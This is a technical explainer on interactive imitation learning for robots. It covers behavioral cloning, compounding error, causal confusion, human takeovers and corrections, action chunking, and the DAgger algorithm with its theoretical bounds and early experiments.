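# Interactive and Correction-Based Data Collection for Robot Imitation Learning

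## Robot imitation from recorded demonstrations, and three ways to bring the expert back

In imitation learning, a robot learns a skill from examples of someone performing it, so it needs no hand-written control code or numerical score for good outcomes. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces the simplest version of the method to Widrow and Smith in 1964. By the 1980s, researchers were using it to keep a car in its lane, and they now use it to train robot arms to fold laundry and assemble boxes.

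In the simplest version of imitation learning, the expert records demonstrations and has no further role. Interactive methods bring the expert back while the robot is acting. In *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, Welte and Rayyes (2025) use "interactive" to mean that a human gives feedback, not merely that the robot acts on its surroundings. They describe a procedure in which engineers train the robot on demonstrations, let it try the task, and have a person correct it when it goes wrong.

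### One task and its vocabulary

When a robot arm moves a mug from a table to a shelf, the *state* of the world at each moment includes the angles of the arm's joints, the mug's position and weight, and how slippery it is. The robot has no access to most of this, only to an *observation*, typically a few camera images plus its own joint readings. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out that an image can be good evidence of an object's shape while leaving its mass and friction uncertain. A person nearby often knows more, for instance that the mug is full. In the notation of *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the human acts on the full state $x_t$, while the robot acts only on an observation $o_t = \mathcal{O}(x_t)$ derived from it.

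An *action* is one command to the robot. For an arm with a simple gripper, it is often seven numbers: three for a small shift of the hand, three for a small rotation and one for the gripper. The *policy* is the function that maps the robot's observations to actions, and today it is almost always a neural network. A *rollout* is one run of a policy, on the robot or in simulation, and the *horizon*, written $T$, is the number of time steps in it. If the arm receives ten commands a second and takes thirty seconds to move the mug to the shelf, $T$ is 300.

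The policy being trained is the *learner* (some papers say "novice"), and it imitates the *expert* (or "teacher"), which can be a person or a program. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) used a person as the expert for a racing game and a planning program for Super Mario Bros. The choice of expert matters a lot for the effort of collecting data, since a program can answer thousands of queries without tiring.

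### From recordings to a policy

Somebody first has to show the robot the task, usually by *teleoperation*, in which a person drives the arm from a distance with a joystick, a virtual-reality headset and hand tracking, or a second arm whose joints match the robot's own. The log records an observation and a command at each time step, and training needs these pairs. The alternative is hand-guiding, or kinesthetic teaching, in which the person takes hold of the arm and moves it through the task. Hand-guiding is intuitive, but its log is harder to interpret. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) note in *Compliant Residual DAgger* that when a person corrects the robot by hand, the recorded positions result partly from the person's push, so the same positions can have a different result without the hand. They therefore record forces as well.

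*Behavioral cloning* turns such a log into a policy by ordinary supervised learning, the technique that trains a network to put names to photographs. The observation is the input and the expert's action is the correct answer. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets it out in steps. Cut all the demonstrations into $M$ separate pairs $(s_j, a_j)$, ignoring the order in which they occurred. (Like much of the theory, Santana writes the state $s$ for the policy's input; on a real robot, read "observation".) Then adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the average error small:

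$$\theta^* \approx \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \lVert a_j - \pi_\theta(s_j)\rVert^2$$

Here $\pi_\theta(s_j)$ is the action the network predicts, and the loss is the squared distance between that action and the expert's. When the robot chooses among discrete actions, the loss is instead the negative logarithm of the probability the policy assigns to the expert's choice.

The formula compares the policy's actions with the demonstrated ones and doesn't measure whether the mug ended up standing. So a policy can score well on held-out demonstrations and still fail at the task. Gao and colleagues draw this point from robomimic, a comparison of six learning algorithms on eight manipulation tasks.

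Training with squared error also works poorly when demonstrators do the same task in different ways. If half of them lift the mug by its handle and half by its rim, the prediction with the smallest average error lies between the two, where there may be nothing to grip. Newer policies avoid this by learning a distribution over actions and sampling from it. Gao and colleagues report 83.3% success for a policy of this kind on an insertion task with a one-millimetre tolerance, compared with 6.7% for plain regression.

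Many policies are now *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), large pre-trained networks that map camera images and an instruction such as "put the mug on the shelf" to robot actions. Engineers take a model trained on images and text and train it further on robot data, often from many different robots. The scale is new, but these models still learn mostly from the expert's recorded actions. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes a VLA for folding clothes whose training starts with behavioral cloning, before any interaction takes place.

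Many policies also predict an *action chunk*, which is several future actions at once. The policy outputs $H$ actions, and the robot carries out the first $K$ before the policy takes in a new observation and predicts again. The base policy that Xu and colleagues set out to improve runs once a second and predicts 32 hand positions spaced a tenth of a second apart. These cover a little over three seconds of motion, and roughly the first ten are scheduled before the next prediction. Chunks make motion more coordinated and save computation, but the later actions in a chunk are based on an old observation. If a mug slips just after a prediction, it keeps slipping until the next one unless a faster controller reacts.

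### Two faults of recorded data

A competent demonstrator's log doesn't show how to recover from the learner's mistakes. If the learner closes the gripper a centimetre too far to the left, the mug may hang at an angle. No demonstrator let the mug hang like that, so no pair in the training data shows how to correct it. Santana lists several possible causes of the initial error: a network too small to reproduce the expert, too few demonstrations, noisy sensors and motor delays. Whatever the cause, the learner is now in a state that is missing from its data, and its next action is likely to be worse than the last.

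A robot's actions change what it observes next, so its mistakes can lead it to states that differ from those in the training data. This difference is called *covariate shift*, and it lets a small early mistake grow into a large one, which is called *compounding error*. Ordinary supervised learning does not have this problem, because mislabeling one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next. Very large training sets have not eliminated covariate shift in robots. *DeMaVLA* reports that, despite large-scale pre-training, folding many kinds of clothing still led its policy into failure states that passive demonstrations could hardly cover.

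The other fault is that the policy can learn the wrong rule from the states that the data do contain. Suppose a small lamp on the gripper lights up whenever the fingers are closed. In the recordings, the lamp is lit for the hundreds of steps in which the expert holds the mug, and dark for the rest. A policy that commands "closed" whenever the lamp is lit, and "open" otherwise, matches the expert on every step except the one where the expert closes the fingers on the mug and the one where the expert opens them to leave it on the shelf. Its average error is tiny, but when it runs on its own it never picks up the mug, because the lamp starts dark and the policy therefore keeps the fingers open.

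The lamp is a *nuisance cue*, an observed feature that correlates with the expert's action but does not cause it. A policy's reliance on such cues is called *causal misattribution*, causal confusion or causal misidentification. De Haan and colleagues give the example of a car whose dashboard light turns on when the driver brakes. Held-out demonstrations do not expose the fault, because the lamp and grip agree there too. It appears when the learner's own actions start to affect what it observes.

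### Three forms of interaction

Both faults appear only when the learner acts, which is why an expert is present at that point. Interactive methods differ mainly in who controls the arm and which time steps are labeled with an expert action. For example, in a hypothetical rollout of 300 steps, the gripper begins to drift off the mug around step 200.

| Form | Who moves the arm | Steps with expert input | What the expert supplies |
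|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | The learner, for all 300 steps | All 300 | The action the expert would have taken in each state |
| Takeover | The learner, except that a human drives during steps 211 to 250 | 40 | The commands that the human gave |
| Small corrections | The learner throughout, while a human pushes during steps 201 to 215 | 15 | The change the human made to the learner's motion |

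In *labelling*, which Ross and colleagues made standard with DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the learner acts and the expert states the right action for every state it visited. The new pairs join the old ones for the next round of training. Because the learner itself was acting when it reached these *on-policy states*, they include the hanging mug. (In early rounds the algorithm can let the expert choose some of the actions that the robot executes.) This works well when the expert is a program, but people find it awkward. Someone steering a car or a robot arm relies on feeling the result of each movement, and Kelly and colleagues object that in pure labelling the human's choice is never executed, so they get no such feedback. Labelling a recording afterwards does not restore the feedback either, and *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023) describes such relabelling as difficult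 in practice and warns that it may worsen the robot's performance.

In a *takeover* the human seizes control from the running policy, drives the robot back to a good state, and hands control back. Kelly and colleagues define this with a *gate*, the rule or person deciding at each moment whether expert or learner controls the robot. Their gate $g(x_t)$ equals 1 when the human judges the state unsafe and 0 otherwise. The action executed is then

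$$g(x_t)\,\pi_H(x_t) + (1-g(x_t))\,\pi_N(o_t)$$

where $\pi_H$ is the human and $\pi_N$ the learner. Only steps with $g = 1$ enter the training data. The gate can also be a program. ThriftyDAgger, for instance, asks for help when a state looks novel or when success looks unlikely.

Takeovers provide expert actions for fewer steps (in the invented case, 260 of the 300 steps have none), but the person is actually driving the robot when those actions are recorded. The moment of the switch remains a weak point. Xu and colleagues observe that if the robot is pressing against something when the human grabs the controls, the force jumps, and the log may contain movements the human never meant. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) softens the switch by blending the robot hand's last command into the operator's over two seconds. During that time, the log keeps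 the operator's command as the label, not the blend the hand executed.

*Small corrections* avoid the switch because the policy keeps running. Xu and colleagues attach a handle near the end of the arm and run a controller that lets the arm yield when pushed. The arm's stiffness is about 1,000 newtons per metre, so a steady push of ten newtons (roughly the weight of a litre of water) moves the robot's hand about a centimetre. The person can feel through the handle where the policy is moving the arm, and can adjust that path without replacing it. A key on the handle marks when a correction starts and stops, and the log records both the policy's command and the person's change to it. The researchers also train on steps without a push, labelling them as a change of zero, so that the policy learns when no correction is needed.

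Some systems require even less from the human. *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes absolute corrections, which give the right action, from relative corrections, which give only a direction, such as "further right". If the robot's action was $a^r$ and the human indicates a direction $h$ of length one, the implied better action is $a^r + e\,h$, where $e$ is a small fixed number. Giving a direction takes less mental effort than giving a demonstration. But the implied action is only an improvement on what the robot did at the time, so it may be out of date or wrong once the policy has improved.

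Policies can learn different things from the same human intervention. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) trains two policies on the same takeover recordings. One learns to produce the human's action directly, and the other learns the difference between that action and the one the original policy proposed. Method names are also unreliable, since much recent work calls takeovers "DAgger". *RePO-VLA* (2026) calls its own comparison method "DAgger-style" rather than "DAgger" because the expert supplies a stretch of corrective motion after a bad state and does not label every state the learner visited.

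### Two meanings of "intervention"

Roboticists usually call a takeover an "intervention". But in causal inference, an intervention (written $do(Y)$) means setting a variable $Y$ from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it, to see what depends on it. For example, one could switch the gripper lamp on and off by hand and watch whether the expert's grip changed. The grip would not change, which would show that the lamp is a nuisance cue.

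Both senses of "intervention" can appear in the same paper. De Haan and colleagues use *do* throughout their theory, and they also reproduce driving results from earlier work in which "Interventions", listed beside distance and collisions, measures how badly a car drives.

This section uses three separate terms to avoid confusion. A *takeover* is a human taking control from the running policy. A *correction* is the human action, or the change to the robot's action, that the log records during any of these interactions. A *causal intervention* sets a variable from outside to see what depends on it. A takeover also sets a variable from outside, the robot's action, but it leaves the lamp connected to the fingers, so it does not test whether the expert pays any attention to the lamp.

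## Compounding error

A cloned policy has two kinds of error, and training measures only one of them. *Prediction error* is how far the policy departs from the expert on states in the demonstrations. *Execution error* is the extra cost that results when the policy runs the robot itself. In the notation of Ross and colleagues, $d_\pi$ is the distribution of states that a policy $\pi$ visits over $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a run. If the expert $\pi^*$ and the learner $\hat\pi$ choose among discrete actions, the two errors are

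$$\epsilon = \Pr_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\hat\pi(s)\neq\pi^*(s)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*).$$

A photo classifier with an error rate of 0.001 makes 0.1 mistakes on average in 100 photographs and 0.2 in 200. At an error rate of $\epsilon$, it makes $T\epsilon$ mistakes on average in $T$ photographs, so the expected total grows only in proportion to $T$. A policy's errors *compound* when its execution error exceeds $T\epsilon$ by a factor that grows with $T$.

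### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how large that factor can get when actions are discrete:

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon.$$

Suppose the learner and the expert start in the same state and chance events affect both alike. They then pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the probability that the learner makes its first mistake at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$, its error rate on the states the expert occupies at that step. These rates add up to $T\epsilon$, so the probability of any mistake is at most $T\epsilon$. A run without mistakes has the same cost as the expert's, and a run with a mistake has a cost at most $T$ higher, because each of the $T$ steps has a cost of at most 1. The learner's expected cost therefore exceeds the expert's by at most $T\epsilon \cdot T = T^2\epsilon$.

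The second factor of $T$ comes from assuming the worst about every step after the first mistake, since the demonstrations don't cover those steps.

Take $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, and suppose the first mistake is equally likely at every step the learner reaches without one. If the learner never recovers, every later action is wrong too, and the expected number of mistakes is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^t\big)\approx 4.9.$$

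If it recovers at once from every mistake, the expected number is just $T\epsilon = 0.1$.

| | Expected mistakes, $T=100$ | Expected mistakes, $T=200$ |
|---|---|---|
| Every mistake recovered at once | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| First mistake never recovered | 4.9 | 18.8 |
| Bound $T^2\epsilon$ | 10 | 40 |

Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the value in the middle row. That value is about half the bound because the first mistake, if there is one, comes about halfway through on average. *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, a set of Harvard lecture slides by Janson (2024), gives an example that comes much closer to the bound. The learner's permitted error is all on the first step, where it errs with probability $T\epsilon = 0.1$. If it errs, it stays in a state that the expert never visits and loses all 99 points of reward that the expert would have collected, so its expected loss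 is 9.9. Its average error rate on the expert's states is still 0.001.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. If a policy agrees with the expert on 99% of demonstrated states and the mug task takes 300 steps, $T^2\epsilon$ is 900. The total cost of a run cannot exceed 300, so the bound guarantees nothing about this policy.

### Recovery cost

The same error rate led to 0.1 mistakes in one case and 4.9 in the other, so the damage depends heavily on what happens after a slip. Ross and colleagues measure this with a quantity $u$, the *recovery cost*, which is the most that one wrong action can add to total cost if the expert acts from then on. Write $Q^{\pi^*}_{k}(s,a)$ for the expected cost of the last $k$ steps when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert controls it afterwards. Then $u$ is a number such that

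$$Q^{\pi^*}_{T-t+1}(s,a)-Q^{\pi^*}_{T-t+1}(s,\pi^*(s))\le u$$

for every action $a$, every step $t$ and every state $s$ that the learner can reach at that step.

Suppose a robot has 300 steps to move an object to a shelf, with a penalty of 1 for each step by which it falls behind or fails. If it drops a rubber block, an expert can pick the block up in about 15 steps, so $u$ is about 15. If it drops a wine glass early in the run, the glass breaks and even an expert can't recover, so almost all 300 steps are lost and $u$ is close to $T$. When the expert can always return to its usual states within a few steps, $u$ does not grow with the length of the task.

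Recovery cost leads to a second bound,

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\epsilon_{\text{on}},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{on}}$ is the learner's error rate on its own on-policy states. To prove it, compare a run in which the learner hands control to the expert after $t$ steps with one in which it hands over one step later. The two differ by a single learner action, which adds at most $u$, and adds it only when the learner and the expert disagree. Adding up these differences over all $T$ handover times gives the bound. With $\epsilon_{\text{on}} = 0.001$, the extra cost is at most 4.5 for the block and about 90 for the glass.

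A low recovery cost does not by itself protect a cloned policy, because cloning reduces $\epsilon$ and not $\epsilon_{\text{on}}$. DAgger's guarantee depends on reducing $\epsilon_{\text{on}}$, but in the wine glass example $u$ is close to $T$, so even that guarantee is no better than the quadratic one. Labels on states where the glass is already broken are of little use, so the policy has to learn not to drop the glass.

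### Continuous actions

A robot arm's commands are real numbers, and a learner almost never reproduces them exactly. If any difference counts as a mistake, $\epsilon$ is about 1 and the quadratic bound gives no useful guarantee. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) give a class of functions that a learner can estimate from $n$ noise-free examples to within an average distance of about $1/n$, even though the expected rate of inexact matches stays at 1. They add that the more recent analysis in which cloning's error need not grow with the horizon also depends on exact matches.

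So they measure prediction error as a distance between commands, summed over the run, and compare it with execution error. One might hope that small distances stay small if the robot is well behaved. Their definition of well behaved is demanding. Take two runs of the same system with states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and commands $a_t$ and $a'_t$. The system is *stable* if there are constants $C\ge 1$ and $\rho<1$ such that

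$$\lVert x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\rVert\le C\rho^{t}\lVert x_1-x'_1\rVert+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{t-k}\lVert a_k-a'_k\rVert .$$

The effect of any disturbance therefore decays exponentially. A system is *open-loop* stable if this holds for the robot and its surroundings with no policy reacting to the state. It is *closed-loop* stable if this holds when a given policy supplies the commands and the $a_k$ are disturbances added to them.

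Their main theorem assumes both kinds of stability, the second when the expert is in control. It also assumes that the dynamics and the expert are smooth and deterministic, and that the demonstrations are free of noise. The learner does not know the dynamics and must return what they call a simple policy, which is smooth, reacts only to the current state, and has either no randomness or the same randomness in every state. A network trained with squared error roughly fits this description.

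Even so, there are problems in which a learner can reduce prediction error to the order of some $\epsilon_n$ that shrinks as the number $n$ of demonstrations grows, while the worst-case execution error of every simple policy is at least

$$c\,\min\{1.05^{T}\epsilon_n,\ 1/(ML^2)\}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit how steep and how curved the policy may be. Until the error reaches the ceiling on the right, it roughly doubles every 14 steps. At 100 steps the factor $1.05^T$ is about 130, close to the factor of $T$ in the quadratic bound. At 300 steps it is more than two million. The result holds for any way of using the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning with a known cost function. However, this is a worst-case result, so it shows that such problems exist but not how often robots encounter them.

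### Two systems that look the same

The proof relies on a pair of systems that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. Choosing convenient numbers for the construction in Simchowitz and colleagues makes the trap easy to see. The state has two coordinates, $p$ and $q$, and the policy can push on each. Without any push, the next value of $p$ is

- $1.5p+0.75q$ in system A, where the next value of $q$ is $-0.75p$;
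- $-0.875p+0.75q$ in system B, where the next value of $q$ is 0.

Both systems settle to zero when left alone. System A does so only because its coordinates are linked. A large $p$ makes $q$ negative, which then pulls $p$ back down.

Each system has its own expert, but the demonstrations near the origin all start with $p = 0$. There, both experts push $p$ by $-0.75q$ and leave $q$ alone. Copying this cancels the link that kept system A stable, so the learner must now respond to $p$ itself, say with a push of $kp$, but no demonstration shows what $k$ should be. The next $p$ is $(1.5+k)p$ in A and $(-0.875+k)p$ in B. System A is stable only if $k$ is between $-2.5$ and $-0.5$, and B only if $k$ is between $-0.125$ and $1.875$. These ranges don't overlap, so every $k$ fails in at least one system. The best compromise, $k=-0.3125$, multiplies the error by about 1.19 per step in both systems,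 or nearly a thousandfold in 40 steps.

The small initial error in $p$ comes from the other demonstrations, which start in a separate region where the expert's command is a curved function that the learner can only approximate. The expert's command takes the state exactly to zero, while the learner's leaves it slightly off in the $p$ direction. The learner could keep this error from exploding by not copying the push of $-0.75q$, but then it would err on the demonstrated states.

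The instability comes from the feedback between a system and an imperfect copy of its expert, even though neither expert is erratic and neither system is fragile.

### Ways around the exponential growth

A learner that knew the dynamics could avoid this problem by considering only policies that stabilize the system. Without that knowledge, a more complex policy can sometimes help. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional system whose next state is the policy's action plus either $\rho x$ or $-\rho x$, where $x$ is the current state and $\rho>1$ is known but the sign isn't. Any fixed smooth function from state to action fails for one of the signs. A policy that alternates between the actions $-\rho x$ and $\rho x$ succeeds, because one of them brings the state to exactly zero, where it stays. A policy with memory can instead infer the sign from the effect of its last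 action.

In simulations on the hard stable system, plain behavioral cloning performed worse in rollouts as training continued, even though its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling. Over long runs, the system drifted less under random commands than under any learned policy, because it damps random pushes by itself. Diffusion policies, which sample their actions from a learned distribution, did better than plain cloning, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight improved them further.

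If the system is unstable without the expert's feedback, the worst-case execution error of every non-interactive method grows like $2^T\epsilon_n$, up to a constant ceiling. No policy class avoids this, even one that allows memory, randomness and abrupt changes of action. The factor $2^T$ exceeds a billion at 30 steps. The proof requires a state with enough dimensions, about 43 for a 100-step task, because strategies like the alternating policy still work in very small systems.

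Different data can help in unstable systems. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert's states are spread out smoothly in every direction and the expert's feedback is stable. Execution error is then at most proportional to $T$ times the prediction error, plus a term for the thinly covered edges of the data. In the two-system example, spread-out demonstrations would include some with $p\neq 0$, so the learner would see how the expert reacts to $p$.

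Competent experts rarely wander like that on their own, so Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, produce the spread by adding random noise to the expert's commands as the robot executes them. They record the command the expert intended, so the learner sees the correct response to each disturbance. They mix these runs with undisturbed ones because training only on noisy runs can leave an error that no amount of data removes. If the expert and the dynamics are smooth, the remaining trajectory error grows at most linearly with $T$.

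The choice of label matters a great deal. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, cloning the noisy commands was catastrophic at a noise level where cloning the intended commands improved performance. With intended labels, noise injection performed about as well as DAgger on this task, although the learner never acted during data collection. This is good evidence for a simulated runner with a program as its expert, but it may not extend to human demonstrators, for whom random jolts could be a problem in tasks such as moving a full mug. Zhang and colleagues also caution that uniform noise may be unsuitable for very dexterous work.

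### What action chunking changes

Zhang and colleagues prove that action chunking, which requires no change to the demonstrations, can prevent compounding error in open-loop stable systems. If the robot executes long enough chunks without replanning, the squared deviation from the expert's path, summed over the run, is at most a constant times the squared prediction error, and the constant does not depend on the run length $T$.

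A policy that reacts at every step can react wrongly each time, as the learner in the two-system example does, but during a chunk it doesn't react, and the stable system damps the deviation by itself. This is almost the reverse of the usual advice to correct errors as fast as possible. In an invented example, a deviation shrinks by 10% per step during a chunk, and each new prediction magnifies what remains fivefold. Replanning at every step then multiplies the deviation by 4.5 each time. With 16-step chunks, the factor is $5\times0.9^{16}\approx0.93$ per chunk, so the deviation dies out. If each prediction magnified the deviation tenfold, 22-step chunks would be long enough. The necessary length grows only logarithmically with the magnification, and much longer chunks bring little further benefit.

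Predicting a chunk of actions reduces compounding error only if the robot also executes several of them before replanning. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated tool-hanging task from robomimic, with policies trained on 100 demonstrations. They separately varied how many actions the policy predicted and how many the robot executed before replanning. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the number of predicted actions mattered much less. The expert was a deterministic program and the learner observed the full state, so neither conflicting demonstrations nor missing information can explain the gain.

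Action chunking tends to suit robot arms because their commands are usually target positions for the hand, and a fast low-level controller steers the hand toward each target, which makes the response to these commands stable. Chunking made performance much worse on HalfCheetah, which has no such controller. In an unstable system, a deviation keeps growing until the chunk ends.

The proof also assumes that the learned policy would be stable in at least some model of the robot, which ordinary training does not enforce. Stabilizing the hand also does not necessarily stabilize the object it holds. A centimetre's difference in grip can determine whether a mug stays put or falls, and no stability condition of this kind holds across that boundary. Chunking can keep the arm's small errors from growing as it reaches for the mug, but the policy cannot learn from chunking what to do after the mug slips.

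## DAgger: expert labels on the states the learner visits

A policy can learn what to do after a mug slips only from examples in which a mug has slipped. In DAgger, Ross and colleagues run the learner's policy and let its own mistakes cause such slips. They ask the expert for the right action in each state the policy visits, then retrain the policy on all the data collected so far.

In 2010, before DAgger, Ross and Bagnell proposed two ways of training on the learner's own states, but both were awkward to use. Forward training fits a separate policy for each time step, so the 300-step mug task would need 300 policies, trained one after another. SMILe trains one policy per round and picks among them at random at every step, so the robot still sometimes follows the early, bad ones. DAgger avoids both problems by returning a single deterministic policy.

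### The algorithm

DAgger needs an expert $\pi^*$, a number of rounds $N$, and a class $\Pi$ of policies to choose from, such as all possible settings of a network's weights.

1. Start with an empty dataset $\mathcal D$ and any policy $\hat\pi_1$ in $\Pi$.
2. In round $i$, form the mixed policy $\pi_i=\beta_i\pi^*+(1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$.
3. Run $\pi_i$ for one or more rollouts of $T$ steps.
4. Pair every visited state with the expert's action there: $\mathcal D_i=\{(s,\pi^*(s))\}$.
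5. Add the new pairs to the old ones: $\mathcal D\leftarrow\mathcal D\cup\mathcal D_i$.
6. Train the next policy $\hat\pi_{i+1}$ on all of $\mathcal D$, and return to line 2.
7. After $N$ rounds, return the $\hat\pi_i$ that does best in validation.

The mixing weight $\beta_i$ in line 2 is the probability that the robot executes the expert's action, rather than the learner's, at each time step. The label is the expert's action in both cases. Usually $\beta_1=1$, so the first round is ordinary behavioral cloning and the arbitrary starting policy never acts. After that, $\beta_i$ can drop to zero at once or shrink gradually, for example by half each round. Gradual mixing keeps a poor early policy from filling the dataset with states that later policies will never reach.

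Line 7 is there because later policies are not always better. *S2M-Trek* (2026), a project on a wheel-legged robot that transports loose spheres, reports that the policy kept a single sphere from falling in 93% of trials after the first on-policy round but in only 74% after the third.

### Aggregation as no-regret learning

The proof that DAgger works borrows from *online learning*, in which a learner commits to a policy in each round, then sees a loss function $\ell_i$ and pays $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$. Its average *regret* is the amount by which it does worse than the best single policy chosen in hindsight. An algorithm is *no-regret* if

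$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)-\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\pi)\le\gamma_N$$

for some $\gamma_N$ that goes to zero as $N$ grows, even if the losses change from round to round in an unfavourable way.

In DAgger, $\ell_i(\pi)$ measures how badly $\pi$ predicts the expert's actions on the states from round $i$. The loss changes from round to round because each new policy visits different states.

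The simplest online strategy, *Follow-the-Leader*, uses the policy with the lowest total loss over all earlier rounds. If every round contributes the same number of pairs, that total is proportional to the training loss on the combined dataset. Training on the aggregated data in line 6, rather than only on the latest batch, is therefore Follow-the-Leader.

Follow-the-Leader is not always no-regret. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the losses are $0.5x$ in the first round and then $-x$, $x$, $-x$ and so on. After each round, Follow-the-Leader sets $x$ to $-1$ or $1$, whichever has the lower total loss so far, and then incurs a loss of 1 in the next round. Keeping $x$ at 0 would have given zero loss in every round, so the average regret stays near 1.

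*Strongly convex* losses, which curve upward everywhere at least as much as some fixed parabola, prevent this. With the loss $(x-z_i)^2$, for instance, the leader is the average of all targets $z_i$ so far, and the hundredth target can move that average by at most a hundredth of the targets' range. The policy stabilizes, and average regret falls roughly as $1/N$.

Any other no-regret method would give the same kind of guarantee. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, loosely describe such methods as doing well on average over the datasets without changing too much between rounds. One example is online gradient descent, which adjusts the current policy on each new batch instead of retraining on all the old data.

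### From disagreement to total cost

Low regret concerns how often the learner disagrees with the expert, and the recovery cost $u$ converts this into task cost. If $\pi_{1:t}$ runs the learner for the first $t$ steps and the expert for the rest, the comparison of successive handover times takes this form in symbols:

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi_{1:t})-J(\pi_{1:t-1})\big]\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}u\,\epsilon_t=uT\epsilon_{\text{on}}.$$

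Here $\epsilon_t$ is the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at step $t$ of its own run, and $\epsilon_{\text{on}}$ is the average of these probabilities.

No-regret learning ensures that at least one policy in the sequence has a low $\epsilon_{\text{on}}$. Let $\epsilon_N$ be the average loss, over all $N$ rounds, of the best single policy in hindsight. The best of the learner's policies can't be worse than their average, which is at most $\epsilon_N+\gamma_N$ by the definition of regret.

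Mixing adds a small penalty because the states come from $\pi_i$ rather than $\hat\pi_i$ alone. The probability that the coin never selects the expert during a rollout is $(1-\beta_i)^T\ge 1-T\beta_i$, so the two state distributions differ by at most $2T\beta_i$. In a 300-step task with $\beta_i$ halving each round, this bound becomes informative around the tenth round. The penalty from earlier rounds shrinks as $N$ grows.

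The main theorem of Ross and colleagues combines these pieces. Suppose the loss is strongly convex, bounded and never smaller than the 0–1 disagreement, and $\beta_i$ shrinks geometrically. Then after a number of rounds of order $uT$, up to logarithmic factors, some policy in the sequence satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon_N+O(1).$$

If $u$ and $\epsilon_N$ stay fixed, the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$, where the bound for cloning grows with $T^2$.

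This version assumes unlimited rollouts in each round. With a fixed number per round, the proof needs on the order of $u^2T^2\log(1/\delta)$ rounds for the guarantee to hold with probability $1-\delta$. For a dropped rubber block, with $u=15$ and $T=300$, $u^2T^2$ is about 20 million. Ross and colleagues ran 20 rounds in their experiments, so the theorem is a better guide to how cost scales with task length than to how many rounds to plan.

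### The first experiments

One test used Super Tux Kart, a racing game where the kart can fall off a floating track at any point. A person supplied the steering labels, and the policy was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image of the screen. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After 5 rounds of DAgger the kart almost never fell, and after 15 it never did. With SMILe it still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. Behavioral cloning did not improve with more data, because the expert's laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake.

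In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the result of each action. The learner saw only features of the screen and of its own recent actions, and used a linear classifier for each of four buttons. Cloning often left Mario stuck against an obstacle because the planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings contained no examples of getting away at close range. DAgger's learner also got stuck, but the planner then labelled those states.

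Ross and colleagues also compared schedules for $\beta_i$ in the Mario experiment, where stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Mario travelled an average of 3,030 units when $\beta_i$ was halved each round, compared with 2,980 when the learner acted alone from the second round on. They suggest that the learner alone produced much near-identical data from places where Mario was stuck, while an occasional expert action freed him and led to more varied states. The difference is only about 1% of a stage, and halving was the best of nine decay rates tested, so this is weak evidence for mixing. Too much mixing clearly slowed learning. With $\beta_i=0.9^{i-1}$, the expert still chose about 14% of the actions in the twentieth round, and performance was still rising when the experiment ended.

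These results show that DAgger can fix faults that remain after behavior cloning, but the experiments used linear policies in two games, where a fall or a stuck character does no damage.

### Whether one policy can fit all the labels

The guarantee is strong only when $\epsilon_N$ is small, and nothing in the algorithm ensures that it is. Early policies may visit unusual states where the right action is harder to learn than the task itself.

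Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) simulated a case like this in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*. A point-shaped robot has to reach a target on a plane, and it weighs four times as much in one corner as elsewhere. The expert's push is a different linear function of the robot's position and velocity in each region. A linear policy cloned from demonstrations came to match the expert, because the demonstrations never entered the heavy corner. DAgger's learner did enter it, and failed to converge because it was trying to fit one linear function to both regions.

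They also prove that unlimited data may not help. In their example, each run has three left-or-right choices, and the policy class contains only "always left" and "always right". The expert first chooses left, which takes it to the left side with probability 3/4 and to the right side with probability 1/4. On the left side it goes left twice more, and on the right side, where going right twice is best, it does that. "Always left" disagrees with the expert 0.5 times per run on average, and "always right" disagrees once, so "always left" is the better policy.

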